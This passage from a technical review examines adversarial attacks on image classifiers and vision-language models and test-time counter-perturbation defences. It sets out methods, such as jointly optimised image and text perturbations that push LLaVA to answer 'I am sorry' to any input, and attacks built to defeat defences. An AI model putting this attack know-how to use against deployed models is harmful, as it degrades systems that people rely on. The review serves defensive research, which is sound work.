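A small step can raise the losses of both networks unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. So even if perturbations made separately for each network partly cancel when added, a single perturbation computed jointly for both may still fool them. If the sum fails, that is evidence about the two perturbations that were added, not about whether the networks share a weakness.

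### Mixing attack types

Attacks can also differ in the kind of change they allow. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares an attacker who picks the more damaging of two attack types for each picture with an "affine adversary" who mixes them. The affine adversary can use a share $\beta$ of the size limit for one type and $1-\beta$ for the other. This keeps the total fixed, unlike the unscaled sums across networks.

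On a linear classifier, mixing two limits on pixel changes gains nothing. Let $D_1$ be the most that the first type can lower the correct class's margin at its full limit, and $D_2$ the most that the second type can. Since the score is linear, scaling a limit by $\beta$ scales the greatest possible damage by $\beta$. The mixture therefore achieves at most

$$\beta D_1+(1-\beta)D_2,$$

which is a weighted average and can't exceed the larger of the two.

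For the score $3x_1+x_2$, an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows a change of $0.3+0.1=0.4$. An L1 limit of 0.2, which bounds the sum of absolute changes, allows 0.6 if the attacker changes only $x_1$. Adding the two perturbations at half strength changes the score by 0.5. Adding them at full strength changes it by 1.0, but uses twice the budget.

Rotations and shifts behave differently. In Tramèr and Boneh's theoretical model, one input carries strong evidence for the class and many others carry weak evidence. Pixel noise changes all the values slightly. A small rotation or shift instead moves the strong input to one of $N$ other positions, where the classifier gives it less weight. If the strong input has value $x_0$ and weight $w_0$, exchanging it with input $i$ lowers the score for a positive example by

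$$(w_0-w_i)(x_0-x_i).$$

When the weights $w_i$ are equal, the attacker wants the position with the lowest $x_i$. If the values are normally distributed, the lowest of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 25 is 1.97 below it. So an attacker can move half of the spatial budget to pixel noise and keep most of the spatial attack's effect. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in this model the mixed attack causes strictly more errors than the better of the two attacks, provided that $N$ is greater than 2, all weights are positive, and the strong input has the largest weight.

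They then tested networks that they had trained to resist both types, using whichever attack was stronger on each training picture. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test pictures.

| Dataset | Attack types | Better attack for each picture | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity noise, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity noise, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
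| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity noise, L1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The large falls are in the spatial rows, as the theory predicts. Tramèr and Boneh treat the 3.1-point fall in the last row as agreement with the linear result. The fall is small, but a perfectly linear network would show none, so the result seems to hold only approximately. Tramèr and Boneh also show that it can fail completely for non-linear classifiers. In one setting, a non-linear classifier can resist either type of noise alone, but no classifier can resist the mixture.

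These results make strong cancellation between pixel noise and spatial changes unlikely, at least when the attacker optimises the noise after moving the picture. In the experiment, the attack drew random rotations and shifts, computed noise for each moved picture, and kept the most damaging result. Noise computed on the original picture might do much less damage once the noisy picture is rotated, because the pattern would no longer line up with what the network responds to.

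### A pair that was weaker than one of its parts

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, combined pixel noise with relighting to protect people from face swapping. A face-swapping model puts the identity from one photograph onto the face in another, and the researchers wanted to alter the first photograph so that the swap no longer resembles the person. The relighting uses seven adjustable numbers to control how light falls on the face from different directions. The researchers computed both changes on eight face recognition networks, then tested them on face-swapping models that the attack had not used.

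An attack counts as a success if the swapped face looks more like someone else in a pool of 1,000 people than like the person whose face was used. The rates below are for a model called MegaGAN. Without any attack, 1.6% of its swaps met this standard.

| Change to the photograph | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.02 | 44.4% |
| Noise up to 0.05 | 62.8% |
| Relighting | 53.6% |
| Noise up to 0.02 and relighting | 79.6% |
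| Noise up to 0.02 and relighting, without smoothing the gradient | 16.3% |

If the noise and the relighting succeeded independently, the pair would succeed in about 74% of cases. The actual rate is slightly higher. The pair also succeeds more often than noise alone at 2.5 times the size. This comparison is a better control than most experiments of this kind offer, although relighting can change pixel values by far more than 0.05.

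Surprisingly, the pair in the last row did much worse than relighting alone. It leaves out a step in the full method that smooths the noise gradient over neighbouring pixels, which usually helps a perturbation transfer. Lyu and colleagues suggest that relighting alone is a smoother problem to optimise, while the pair without smoothing gets stuck in poor local solutions. The noise may also have fitted the eight recognition networks so closely that there was little to gain from a better relighting. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't test the relighting from the failed pair separately.

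In the same paper, Lyu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, noise and relighting together can produce pictures that neither can produce alone. They prove this by taking a direction in which relighting has gone as far as it can and adding noise in the same direction. The combined set of pictures also contains every attack of either type, so the best pair of noise and relighting is at least as strong as the best single attack. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attack will find that pair, and the combined attack in the last row evidently failed to find it.

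### Image and text

Vision-language models take a picture and text as input, and an attacker can perturb either or both. Since one perturbation changes pixels and the other changes words, they can cancel only inside the model, where both affect an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input.

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, report an example of such a conflict in visual entailment, a task in which the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence. Perturbing the picture alone changed the answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". When they also perturbed the text without accounting for the picture's perturbation, the attack failed. They call this a "1+1<1" effect.

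They explain it by the angle between the two shifts in the embedding. If the picture's perturbation moves the embedding by a distance $p$ and the text's by a distance $q$, at an angle $\theta$ to each other, the combined shift has length

$$\sqrt{p^2+q^2+2pq\cos\theta}.$$

When the two shifts are equally long, their sum is shorter than either one if the angle between them exceeds 120°. If the picture's shift is twice as long as the text's, the two perturbations together are weaker than the picture's alone at any angle above about 104°. Both angles follow from simply adding the shifts, which is again the first-order rule.

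Zhang and colleagues measured these angles for separately made perturbations and found values from 0° to 180°. Angles between unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be close to 90°, so the wide range suggests that both attacks often move the embedding along the same few directions, but not always the same way. Their loss functions make this plausible, because each attack maximises the distance from the clean embedding and can do so by moving either way along a direction.

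The angle has the opposite meaning in CLIP, a model that embeds the picture and the text separately and compares them. An attacker wants to push these embeddings apart. If the picture's embedding moves by $\delta_i$ and the text's by $\delta_t$, the gap between them changes by $\delta_i-\delta_t$, which is in effect the subtraction that Borji and colleagues carried out on the pixels. Shifts in the same direction therefore cancel, and shifts in opposite directions reinforce each other.

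### What the averages show

The 1+1<1 example is a single case, and most of the averages show the opposite. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for perturbations made separately. The retrieval task is to find the text that belongs to a Flickr30K photograph. ALBEF and CLIP are the models, and "summary" means the attack used only the part of the embedding that summarises the whole input.

| Task, model and attacked embedding | Text | Image | Both | Expected if independent |
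|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, ALBEF, separate embeddings | 7.30 | 59.20 | 66.40 | 62.2 |
| Retrieval, ALBEF, separate embeddings, summary | 10.10 | 48.70 | 64.80 | 53.9 |
| Retrieval, CLIP with a vision transformer | 19.60 | 56.20 | 64.00 | 64.8 |
| Entailment, ALBEF, separate embeddings | 20.74 | 31.78 | 39.53 | 45.9 |
| Entailment, ALBEF, joint embedding | 33.17 | 42.28 | 52.72 | 61.4 |

The last column is the chance that at least one of two independent attacks succeeds. For the first row it is $1-0.927\times0.408$, or 62.2%. The pair succeeds more often than this in the two ALBEF retrieval rows, about as often on CLIP, and less often in both entailment rows.

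A combined success rate above or below the independent rate does not show whether individual pairs conflict. If the same inputs are easy for both attacks, their successes overlap, and the pair falls below the independent rate even if no perturbation weakens another. This overlap alone might explain the entailment figures. If the attacks succeed on entirely different inputs, the combined rate in the first row could reach $7.30+59.20=66.50\%$ without either perturbation strengthening the other. The measured rate was 66.40%.

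The second row is more informative, because the separate rates add up to only 58.80% while the pair reached 64.80%. If the rates count inputs on which the model fails, then on at least 6% of all inputs the pair succeeded where neither perturbation did alone. So the perturbations sometimes cooperate in a model where they also sometimes conflict. Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of inputs on which one perturbation succeeds but the pair fails, which would measure the conflict.

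In one comparison, from a later entailment test, a separately made pair of image and text perturbations succeeded less often than an attack on the image alone. The image attack succeeded on 77.30% of inputs for ALBEF and 72.47% for a similar model, TCL, while the pair succeeded on 70.57% and 66.46%. If the pair used the same image perturbation, adding the text perturbation made the attack weaker. But Zhang and colleagues don't say that the image perturbations were identical, and a weaker image attack within the pair would give the same result.

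### Making the two perturbations together

Zhang and colleagues avoid the conflict by perturbing the text first and then computing the image perturbation with the altered text in place. For models with a joint embedding $E(\text{image},\text{text})$, they maximise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(E(x_i',x_t'),E(x_i,x_t')\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(E(x_i',x_t'),E(x_i,x_t)\big),$$

where $x_i$ and $x_t$ are the clean image and text, primes mark the perturbed versions, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of distance. They set $\alpha$ to 3. The first term rewards the image perturbation for moving the embedding at all. The second rewards it for moving the embedding further from where it was before either attack.

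The second term also sets the sign of the image's shift relative to the text's. Before the image changes, only this term has a non-zero gradient, because the altered text has already moved the embedding by $\delta_t$. For half the squared distance, the gradient with respect to the pixels is $J^{\top}\delta_t$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the embedding. Following this gradient pushes the embedding further in the direction the text moved it. With this term added, most of the angles between the two shifts were below 90°.

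The success rate rose most for CLIP. The table again covers retrieval of the matching text, with MSCOCO as a second set of photographs.

| Model and photographs | Made separately | Made together |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, Flickr30K | 65.70% | 70.60% |
| ALBEF, MSCOCO | 60.54% | 58.84% |
| CLIP, Flickr30K | 64.00% | 73.80% |
| CLIP, MSCOCO | 46.34% | 50.98% |

In the entailment test, making the image and text perturbations together raised the attack's success rate from 70.57% to 79.27% for ALBEF and from 66.46% to 76.43% for TCL. Both rates are also higher than those of the image-only attack, so the text perturbation no longer weakened the image perturbation. Coordination doesn't always help, though, since it slightly lowered the rate for ALBEF on MSCOCO.

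A more recent result on larger models has the same pattern. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, tried to make the chatbot-style model LLaVA reply "I am sorry" to any picture and question. They scored the attack by the similarity of the model's reply to that sentence. Clean inputs scored 0.42. The image perturbation alone scored 0.693, and the text perturbation alone scored 0.681. Using both without joint optimisation scored 0.793, and optimising them together scored 0.872.

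The separate gains over the clean score add up to 0.53. Together, the perturbations gained 0.37 without joint optimisation and 0.45 with it, so even the jointly optimised pair gained less than that sum. This doesn't necessarily mean the perturbations conflict, because both target the same reply and the score can't rise above 1.

The paper is weaker evidence than these numbers make it seem. Fang and colleagues give the size limit for the image perturbation as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another. They also attribute part of the gain to a term meant to align the image and text gradients. As printed, the term is the size of the product of the two gradients, and the attack minimises it, which would discourage alignment. The product also isn't defined in the usual sense unless the two gradients have the same number of entries. The advantage of joint optimisation may be real, but the printed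 formula doesn't explain it.

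## Perturbations computed to undo an attack

A defender who receives an attacked picture $x' = x + a$ doesn't know $a$ and so can't subtract it. The defender also can't compute the perturbations that Borji and colleagues subtracted, because that requires the clean picture. A targeted attack towards the correct label would usually restore the correct classification, but a defender who knew that label wouldn't need a classifier. A counter-perturbation therefore needs a loss that the defender can compute from $x'$ and the network alone.

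That loss has to work for both clean and attacked pictures. The network's current label is probably right for a clean picture and should stay, but it is probably wrong for an attacked one and should change. A counter-perturbation that strengthens the current label protects clean pictures but preserves the wrong label on successfully attacked ones, while one that weakens the current label does the reverse.

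### Strengthening the current label

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, chose to strengthen it. Let $\hat y(x')$ be the label that the classifier $f$ gives the received picture. Their defence looks for

$$\gamma=\arg\min_{\zeta}\,L\big(f(x'+\zeta),\,\hat y(x')\big),$$

where $L$ is cross-entropy, and classifies $x'+\gamma$ instead of $x'$. In practice it takes two sign steps down the loss.

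This defence can't be expected to rescue a picture that is already on the wrong side of a class boundary, because its steps make the network more confident in the wrong label. It helps earlier, while the attacker is still searching. An attacker who can only query the defended network shifts the picture slightly and checks whether the loss rises. The defence shifts the picture back before the network classifies it, so the attacker sees little change in the loss.

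Alfarra and colleagues work this out for SimBA, an attack that tries random directions and keeps the steps that raise the loss. Suppose the attack steps by $\varepsilon$ and the defence steps back along the same direction by $(1-c)\varepsilon$, which leaves a net step of $c\varepsilon$. If $c\le 0$, the attack never gets anywhere. If $c$ lies between 0 and 1, the query budget in their bound grows by the factor

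$$G(c)=\frac{\rho/n-M\varepsilon/2}{(\rho/n-cM\varepsilon/2)\,c},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $\rho$ is the precision the attack has to reach, and $M$ limits how fast the gradient can change. For a nearly linear loss, $M$ is close to zero and the factor is about $1/c$, so stepping halfway back doubles the budget. The theorem assumes that the defence steps along exactly the attacker's direction. The real defence follows its own gradient and won't match it.

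Against AutoAttack, the defence improved the robustness of five adversarially trained networks by an average of 19% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on CIFAR-100. Given the formula, I doubt that these networks became harder to fool. If the defence never changes a label, the defended network misclassifies exactly the same pictures as the undefended one, and the gain would come from AutoAttack failing to find those errors. Alfarra and colleagues report that worst-case robustness also improved against an attack tailored to their defence, with the original network's robustness as a lower bound. The same doubt applies to that improvement.

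### Changing the loss on many classes at once

Wu and colleagues proposed Hedge Defense in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as a Defense* (2021). As Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, describe it, the method raises the cross-entropy for all $K$ classes together:

$$\max_{\zeta}\ \sum_{c=1}^{K}L\big(f(x'+\zeta),\,c\big).$$

Summing the cross-entropy gradient over all labels gives

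$$\sum_k (Kp_k-1)\,\nabla z_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $z_k$ its score. With three classes at probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. If the three score gradients are equally long and at right angles, a step up this loss strengthens the current label, just as the anti-adversary does.

Hedge Defense can therefore restore the right label to an attacked picture only if its perturbation affects some classes more than others. Wu and colleagues found that the loss surface is smoother around the right label, so a step that raises the loss on every class should raise it least on the right one, making that class more probable relative to the others. They used the method on adversarially trained networks, and other networks may not have the same smoothness.

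*Improving Transformation-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples with First-order Perturbations* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) starts from the observation that a small further change to an attacked picture can raise the probability of the correct class. In one example, a network gave an attacked picture of a ship a 99% probability of belonging to another class and a 0.0014% probability of being a ship. A single small step computed for some other class raised the probability of "ship" to between 3.7% and 29.7%, depending on the class.

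Their defence picks $N$ classes at random, computes one sign step $\eta_i$ for each, and adds the sum after clipping it to a size limit:

$$\tilde x=x'+\Pi\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\eta_i(x')\Big).$$

The experiments used nine classes, steps of 4/255 and a limit of 8/255. In the main version, each step lowers the loss on its target class. If the sum covered every class and used plain gradients, its direction would be exactly opposite to that of Hedge Defense.

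The table shows how the targeted version affected the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with mixup, a method that blends pairs of training pictures. Accuracies are in per cent, and the attacks use 200-step PGD.

| Pictures | No defence | Gaussian noise | Steps towards random classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted attack | 3.1 | 8.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted attack | at most 1 | 27.9 | 63.1 |
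| CIFAR-10, clean | 93.8 | – | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted attack | 5.2 | 5.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100, targeted attack | at most 1 | 4.1 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 74.2 | – | 8.3 |

On CIFAR-100, the defended network classified four times as many pictures correctly after a targeted attack as it did without one. This is hard to explain if the defence specifically cancels the attack. The defence seems to push a picture out of its current class, whatever that class is, so an attacked picture loses a wrong label and a clean one loses a correct label.

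The untargeted version steps away from the random classes, which is roughly the direction Hedge Defense takes. It left clean accuracy much higher, at 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and 66.0% on CIFAR-100. But most of the published results on attacked pictures come from the targeted version, so the good clean accuracy and the good attacked accuracy were obtained with different settings.

Noise accounts for a larger share of the gain when the network is adversarially trained. Against a 10-step untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, Zhang and Xu's method raised accuracy from 46.7% to 60.1%, while Gaussian noise reached 55.6% and random rotation 57.8%. On CIFAR-100, noise and their method both reached 32.6%.

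A separate detector, like the one Morimoto and colleagues use, could keep the defence from altering clean pictures, but the defence would then work only as well as the detector.

### Strengthening and suppressing selected neurons

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations*, looked for a sign of the attack inside the network. They define the influence of a neuron $n$ in a hidden layer as

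$$\sigma_n=\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial\varphi_n}\,\varphi_n,$$

where $\varphi_n$ is the neuron's average output and $y_c$ is the confidence in the predicted class. Across many kinds of attack, the neurons with the most influence on clean pictures lost influence and those with the least gained some.

To reverse this, they prepare perturbations in advance from clean pictures that the network classifies correctly. For each one, they take the five most influential neurons in a layer (the front) and the five least influential (the tail), and compute the pixel gradient $\rho$ of

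$$\ell=\sum_{\text{tail}}\varphi_n-\sum_{\text{front}}\varphi_n.$$

The defender stores these gradients in a pool. When a new picture arrives, the method compares its remaining neurons with a template, picks the stored gradient with the closest similarity score, and computes

$$x_{\text{def}}=x'+\text{mean}(x')\,\frac{\rho}{\max\rho-\min\rho}.$$

The printed formula has the wrong sign. Adding the gradient of $\ell$ raises $\ell$, which strengthens the tail and weakens the front, the opposite of the stated aim. The code may well subtract the gradient.

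The size of the correction is a bigger worry. Chen and colleagues say that it grows with the attack, but the formula scales it by the picture's average brightness, which a faint perturbation barely alters. At an average pixel value of 0.45, the correction shifts the most brightened and most darkened pixels by amounts that differ by 0.45, or about 115 of 255 brightness levels. A noise control of that size would be informative, but their ten comparison defences don't include one.

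In the reported results on AlexNet with CIFAR-10 pictures, the method restored the right label for about 98% of attacked pictures on average, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.24% to 92.59%. With a pool made from only ten clean pictures, it still restored the right label for about 82% of 1,000 attacked pictures. The defender computed these perturbations beforehand from other pictures, so they can't contain the negatives of the individual attacks. If they work as described, they cancel the attacks' effects in the output, not the attacks themselves in the pixels. It remains unclear how a single similarity score could pick out a helpful perturbation among 100 classes.

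### Moving CLIP away from its own embedding

Test-time Counterattacks, the defence that Xing and colleagues propose, uses no label at all. They built it for CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with the embeddings of short texts such as "a photo of a dog". With $E$ as the picture encoder, the counterattack solves

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\|E(x'+\delta)-E(x')\|.$$

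The method moves the received picture's embedding as far as possible from its starting point. Its loss, like other distance losses measured from the network's own output, has no slope at $\delta=0$, so the method has to start from random noise.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Draw noise $n$ with every pixel value between −4/255 and 4/255.
2. Measure how far the noise moves the embedding, relative to the embedding's length: $\tau=\|E(x'+n)-E(x')\|/\|E(x')\|$.
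3. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the picture as clean and classify it with only the noise added.
4. If $\tau$ is below 0.2, take two PGD steps up the distance, then add a weighted average of the starting noise and the perturbations after each step.

The weights are proportional to $e^{2j}$ for step $j$. With two steps they are about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, so the last perturbation gets most of the weight.

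The threshold in step 3 relies on what Xing and colleagues call false stability. On images attacked with PGD, small noise moved CLIP's embedding unusually little, and only larger noise moved it a lot.

They tested the defence on 16 datasets against 10-step PGD attacks by an attacker who knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. They also adapted the anti-adversary and Hedge Defense to CLIP with the same limit of 4/255. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

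| Defence | Clean | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51 | 2.70 | 0.09 |
| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 61.61 | 3.86 | 0.06 |
| Averaging over nine flipped and cropped views | 61.79 | 33.28 | 7.79 |
| Anti-adversary | 57.35 | 12.01 | 0.53 |
| Hedge Defense | 56.62 | 13.81 | 1.19 |
| Test-time Counterattacks | 59.75 | 39.17 | 20.63 |

For the stronger attack, the counterattack took five steps instead of two, and clean accuracy then fell to 55.99%.

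The noise row is the control that the saliency experiment lacked. Noise of the same maximum size restored hardly any accuracy, so the direction of the counterattack matters. But against the weaker attack, flipping and cropping (in the next row) needed no gradient and recovered almost as much as the counterattack, although their accuracy varied by about 4 points between runs.

The anti-adversary's loss is designed to keep the current label. If it had always done so, accuracy would have stayed at 61.51% on clean pictures and 2.70% on attacked ones. Both figures changed, so some of the anti-adversary's steps must have crossed class boundaries, and those steps account for every picture it corrected.

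Easy gains on one dataset can raise an average over 16. One of the datasets, PCAM, has two classes of tissue image, and CLIP classifies 52.02% of the clean images correctly, which is about chance. The attack lowers this to almost zero by flipping the correct answers, so a defence that made CLIP guess at random would bring it back to about 50%. Test-time Counterattacks reached 52.85% on PCAM and Hedge Defense 44.74%. Without PCAM, their averages for the weaker attack are 38.3% and 11.7% respectively.

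Scrambling can't explain the results in general. On ImageNet, the counterattack raised accuracy from 1.15% to 38.41%, whereas a random label among the 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time. The counterattack also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 10.3 points, far more than the average drop of 1.76.

### Why leaving the wrong place should lead to the right one

The distance loss doesn't specify where the picture's embedding should end up, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions it can move away in many directions. Xing and colleagues speculate that the attack traps the picture in a "toxic surrounding" and that the encoder is expressive enough to lead it out. That would explain why the embedding moves away, but not why it ends up where it does.

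The size limits provide part of an answer. The counterattack may change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and neither attack in the table changes one by more, so the counterattack can always reach the clean picture. For the counterattack to choose it, the clean picture only has to be further away in the embedding than the alternatives.

A one-dimensional example shows how that could happen. Suppose the embedding is $\tanh(2t)$, which changes quickly near $t=0$ and levels off on both sides. The clean picture is at $t=0$, and an attack has moved it to $t=1$, where the embedding is 0.964. Another step of 1 in the same direction changes the embedding by only 0.035, while a step of 1 back changes it by 0.964. Maximising the distance from the attacked picture's embedding therefore leads back to the clean picture, although the loss doesn't refer to the clean picture.

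The same curve produces false stability. Its slope at $t=1$ is about a fourteenth of its slope at $t=0$, so small noise moves the attacked picture's embedding much less than the clean one's, until the noise is large enough to reach the steep part. The curve is only my illustration, and its weakness is that the gradient leads further away from the clean picture if the starting noise falls on the far side of $t=1$. It isn't obvious how often that would happen in a real network with many sensitive directions.

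Better evidence comes from what happens when the defender raises the threshold on $\tau$, so that more pictures go through the counterattack.

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the 1/255 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.63% | 4.56% |
| 0.1 | 61.46% | 18.14% |
| 0.2 | 59.75% | 39.17% |
| 0.3 | 54.18% | 43.89% |
| 0.4 | 47.75% | 44.52% |

At a threshold of 0.4, accuracy on clean and attacked pictures differs by only about 3 points. Once most pictures go through the counterattack, an earlier attack makes little difference. The final label seems to depend mostly on the visible content, which the attack left almost unchanged. Moving pictures away from correct embeddings lowers accuracy somewhat, but much less than moving them away from wrong embeddings raises it.

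### Two opposite findings about noise

Wu and colleagues had reported that small noise disturbs attacked pictures more than clean ones, which is the opposite of false stability. Both findings could be right. Wu and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers, while Xing and colleagues tested ordinary CLIP, which an attack of 1/255 defeats almost completely. On a network that resists attacks, a successfully attacked picture may barely cross the boundary, so a little noise can push it back across. On CLIP, ten PGD steps can move the picture far past the boundary into a flat region. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both measurements on both kinds of model.

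Xing and colleagues also offer a derivation. To first order, noise $n$ moves the embedding by $Jn$, where $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian. They argue that an attacked picture lies where $J$ responds most strongly in the attack's direction, and that random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. But random noise has a tiny component in any given direction, whether the picture is attacked or clean. For independent noise of equal variance at each pixel, the embedding's average squared movement is proportional to the sum of all squared entries of $J$. False stability therefore requires this sum to be smaller at the attacked picture than at the clean one, and increasing a loss doesn't guarantee that.

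The effect also depends on the strength of the attack. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, measured the movement caused by noise on 20 datasets. As the attack grew stronger, the movement rose, fell or stayed level, depending on the dataset. On a set of sketches, it rose as the attack increased from 1/255 to 4/255, then fell at 8/255. A strongly attacked picture can therefore pass as clean under a fixed threshold of 0.2.

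### Several views of the same picture

Kim and Um replaced the noise test with a different one in Multi-view guided Adaptive Counterattack (MAC). They slightly rotate, shift and rescale the picture, sometimes with added blur, noise or colour changes, and measure how far the embedding moves:

$$d=\frac{\|E(T(v))-E(v)\|}{\|E(v)\|},$$

where $v$ is a view of the picture and $T$ is the random change. This number rose steadily with the strength of the attack on all 20 datasets. Attacked pictures can thus be unusually steady under small pixel noise and unusually fragile under small geometric changes, perhaps because a shift moves the adversarial pattern out of alignment with the features it exploits.

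MAC makes two views of each picture, the original and one altered copy, and runs a four-step counterattack of up to 8/255 on both. It multiplies each counter-perturbation by a weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-0.7)/0.01}}$$

and averages the class scores of the two results. Kim and Um call this weighting soft, but it is close to a switch. The weight is 0.12 at $d=0.68$ and 0.88 at $d=0.72$.

Kim and Um used a harder test than Xing and colleagues, with 100 PGD steps and a limit of 4/255. On ten datasets, MAC classified 45.2% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 6.8% for Test-time Counterattacks. Its clean accuracy was 58.7%, close to undefended CLIP's 58.9%. The gap may be partly due to settings, since Kim and Um ran competing methods with their default values, whereas Xing and colleagues had raised the number of steps for strong attacks. On five other datasets, with a 10-step attack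 and the figures Xing and colleagues had published, MAC still scored higher, at 36.83% compared with 23.93%.

Most of this success depends on the geometric changes. Without them, MAC's accuracy under attack fell from 45.2% to 6.0%, while leaving out blur, noise or colour changes lowered it by at most 2.9 points. Averaging several views without a counterattack helped little in the same tests. The counter-perturbation does seem to help, but only with a reliable signal of when to apply it and some variety in its starting points.

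Other recent defences for CLIP leave the pixels unchanged. R-TPT, for example, adjusts the text prompt separately for each picture. It reached 37.5% in the 100-step test and took 6.73 seconds per picture, compared with 0.14 seconds for MAC.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

Nearly all the figures so far were measured against attackers who didn't know that a counter-perturbation would follow. An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the calculation and looks for a picture that is still misclassified after the correction. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can circumvent test-time defences, citing earlier work by Croce and colleagues. They outline an adaptive attack on their own method but report no results for it.

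Chen and colleagues tested two attacks designed with their neuron-based defence in mind. One was meant to fool the network while keeping the influence of its neurons close to normal, and the other to disturb the neurons that the defence uses to choose a correction. The attacks succeeded on 14.4% to 31.1% of pictures across three networks. Neither attack, as printed, computes its loss on the corrected picture, so an attacker who optimised against the complete defence might do considerably better.

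Kim and Um tested MAC against an attacker whose attack did include the complete defence. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on their ten datasets.

| Defence | Ordinary 100-step PGD | Attack designed against MAC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Test-time Counterattacks | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| MTA, which combines many views of the picture | 25.8 | 29.8 |
| R-TPT | 37.5 | 36.2 |
| MAC | 45.2 | 17.5 |

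MAC lost more than three-fifths of its accuracy under attack. Kim and Um stress that it still did better than Test-time Counterattacks, but only MAC faced an attack designed for it. The 2.4% for Test-time Counterattacks and the 36.2% for R-TPT measure how well an attack on MAC carries over to other defences, not how much accuracy those defences would keep under an attack designed for them.

The remaining 17.5% is also more likely to be too high than too low. Parts of MAC have no usable gradient, so the attack computed the direction of each step as if the whole defence left the picture unchanged. A better approximation could only lower the figure.

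Even so, the figure isn't negligible compared with what adversarial training achieves on the same kind of model. In tests by Xing and colleagues, the best CLIP model fine-tuned on attacked pictures got 10.70% right under a 10-step attack of 4/255. Those models have no hidden correction step, so the attacker already had full knowledge of them. Fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy from 61.51% to 37.58%, whereas MAC barely lowers it. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different datasets and numbers of steps. A single adaptive attack by a defence's own inventors is also a weak basis for trusting it.
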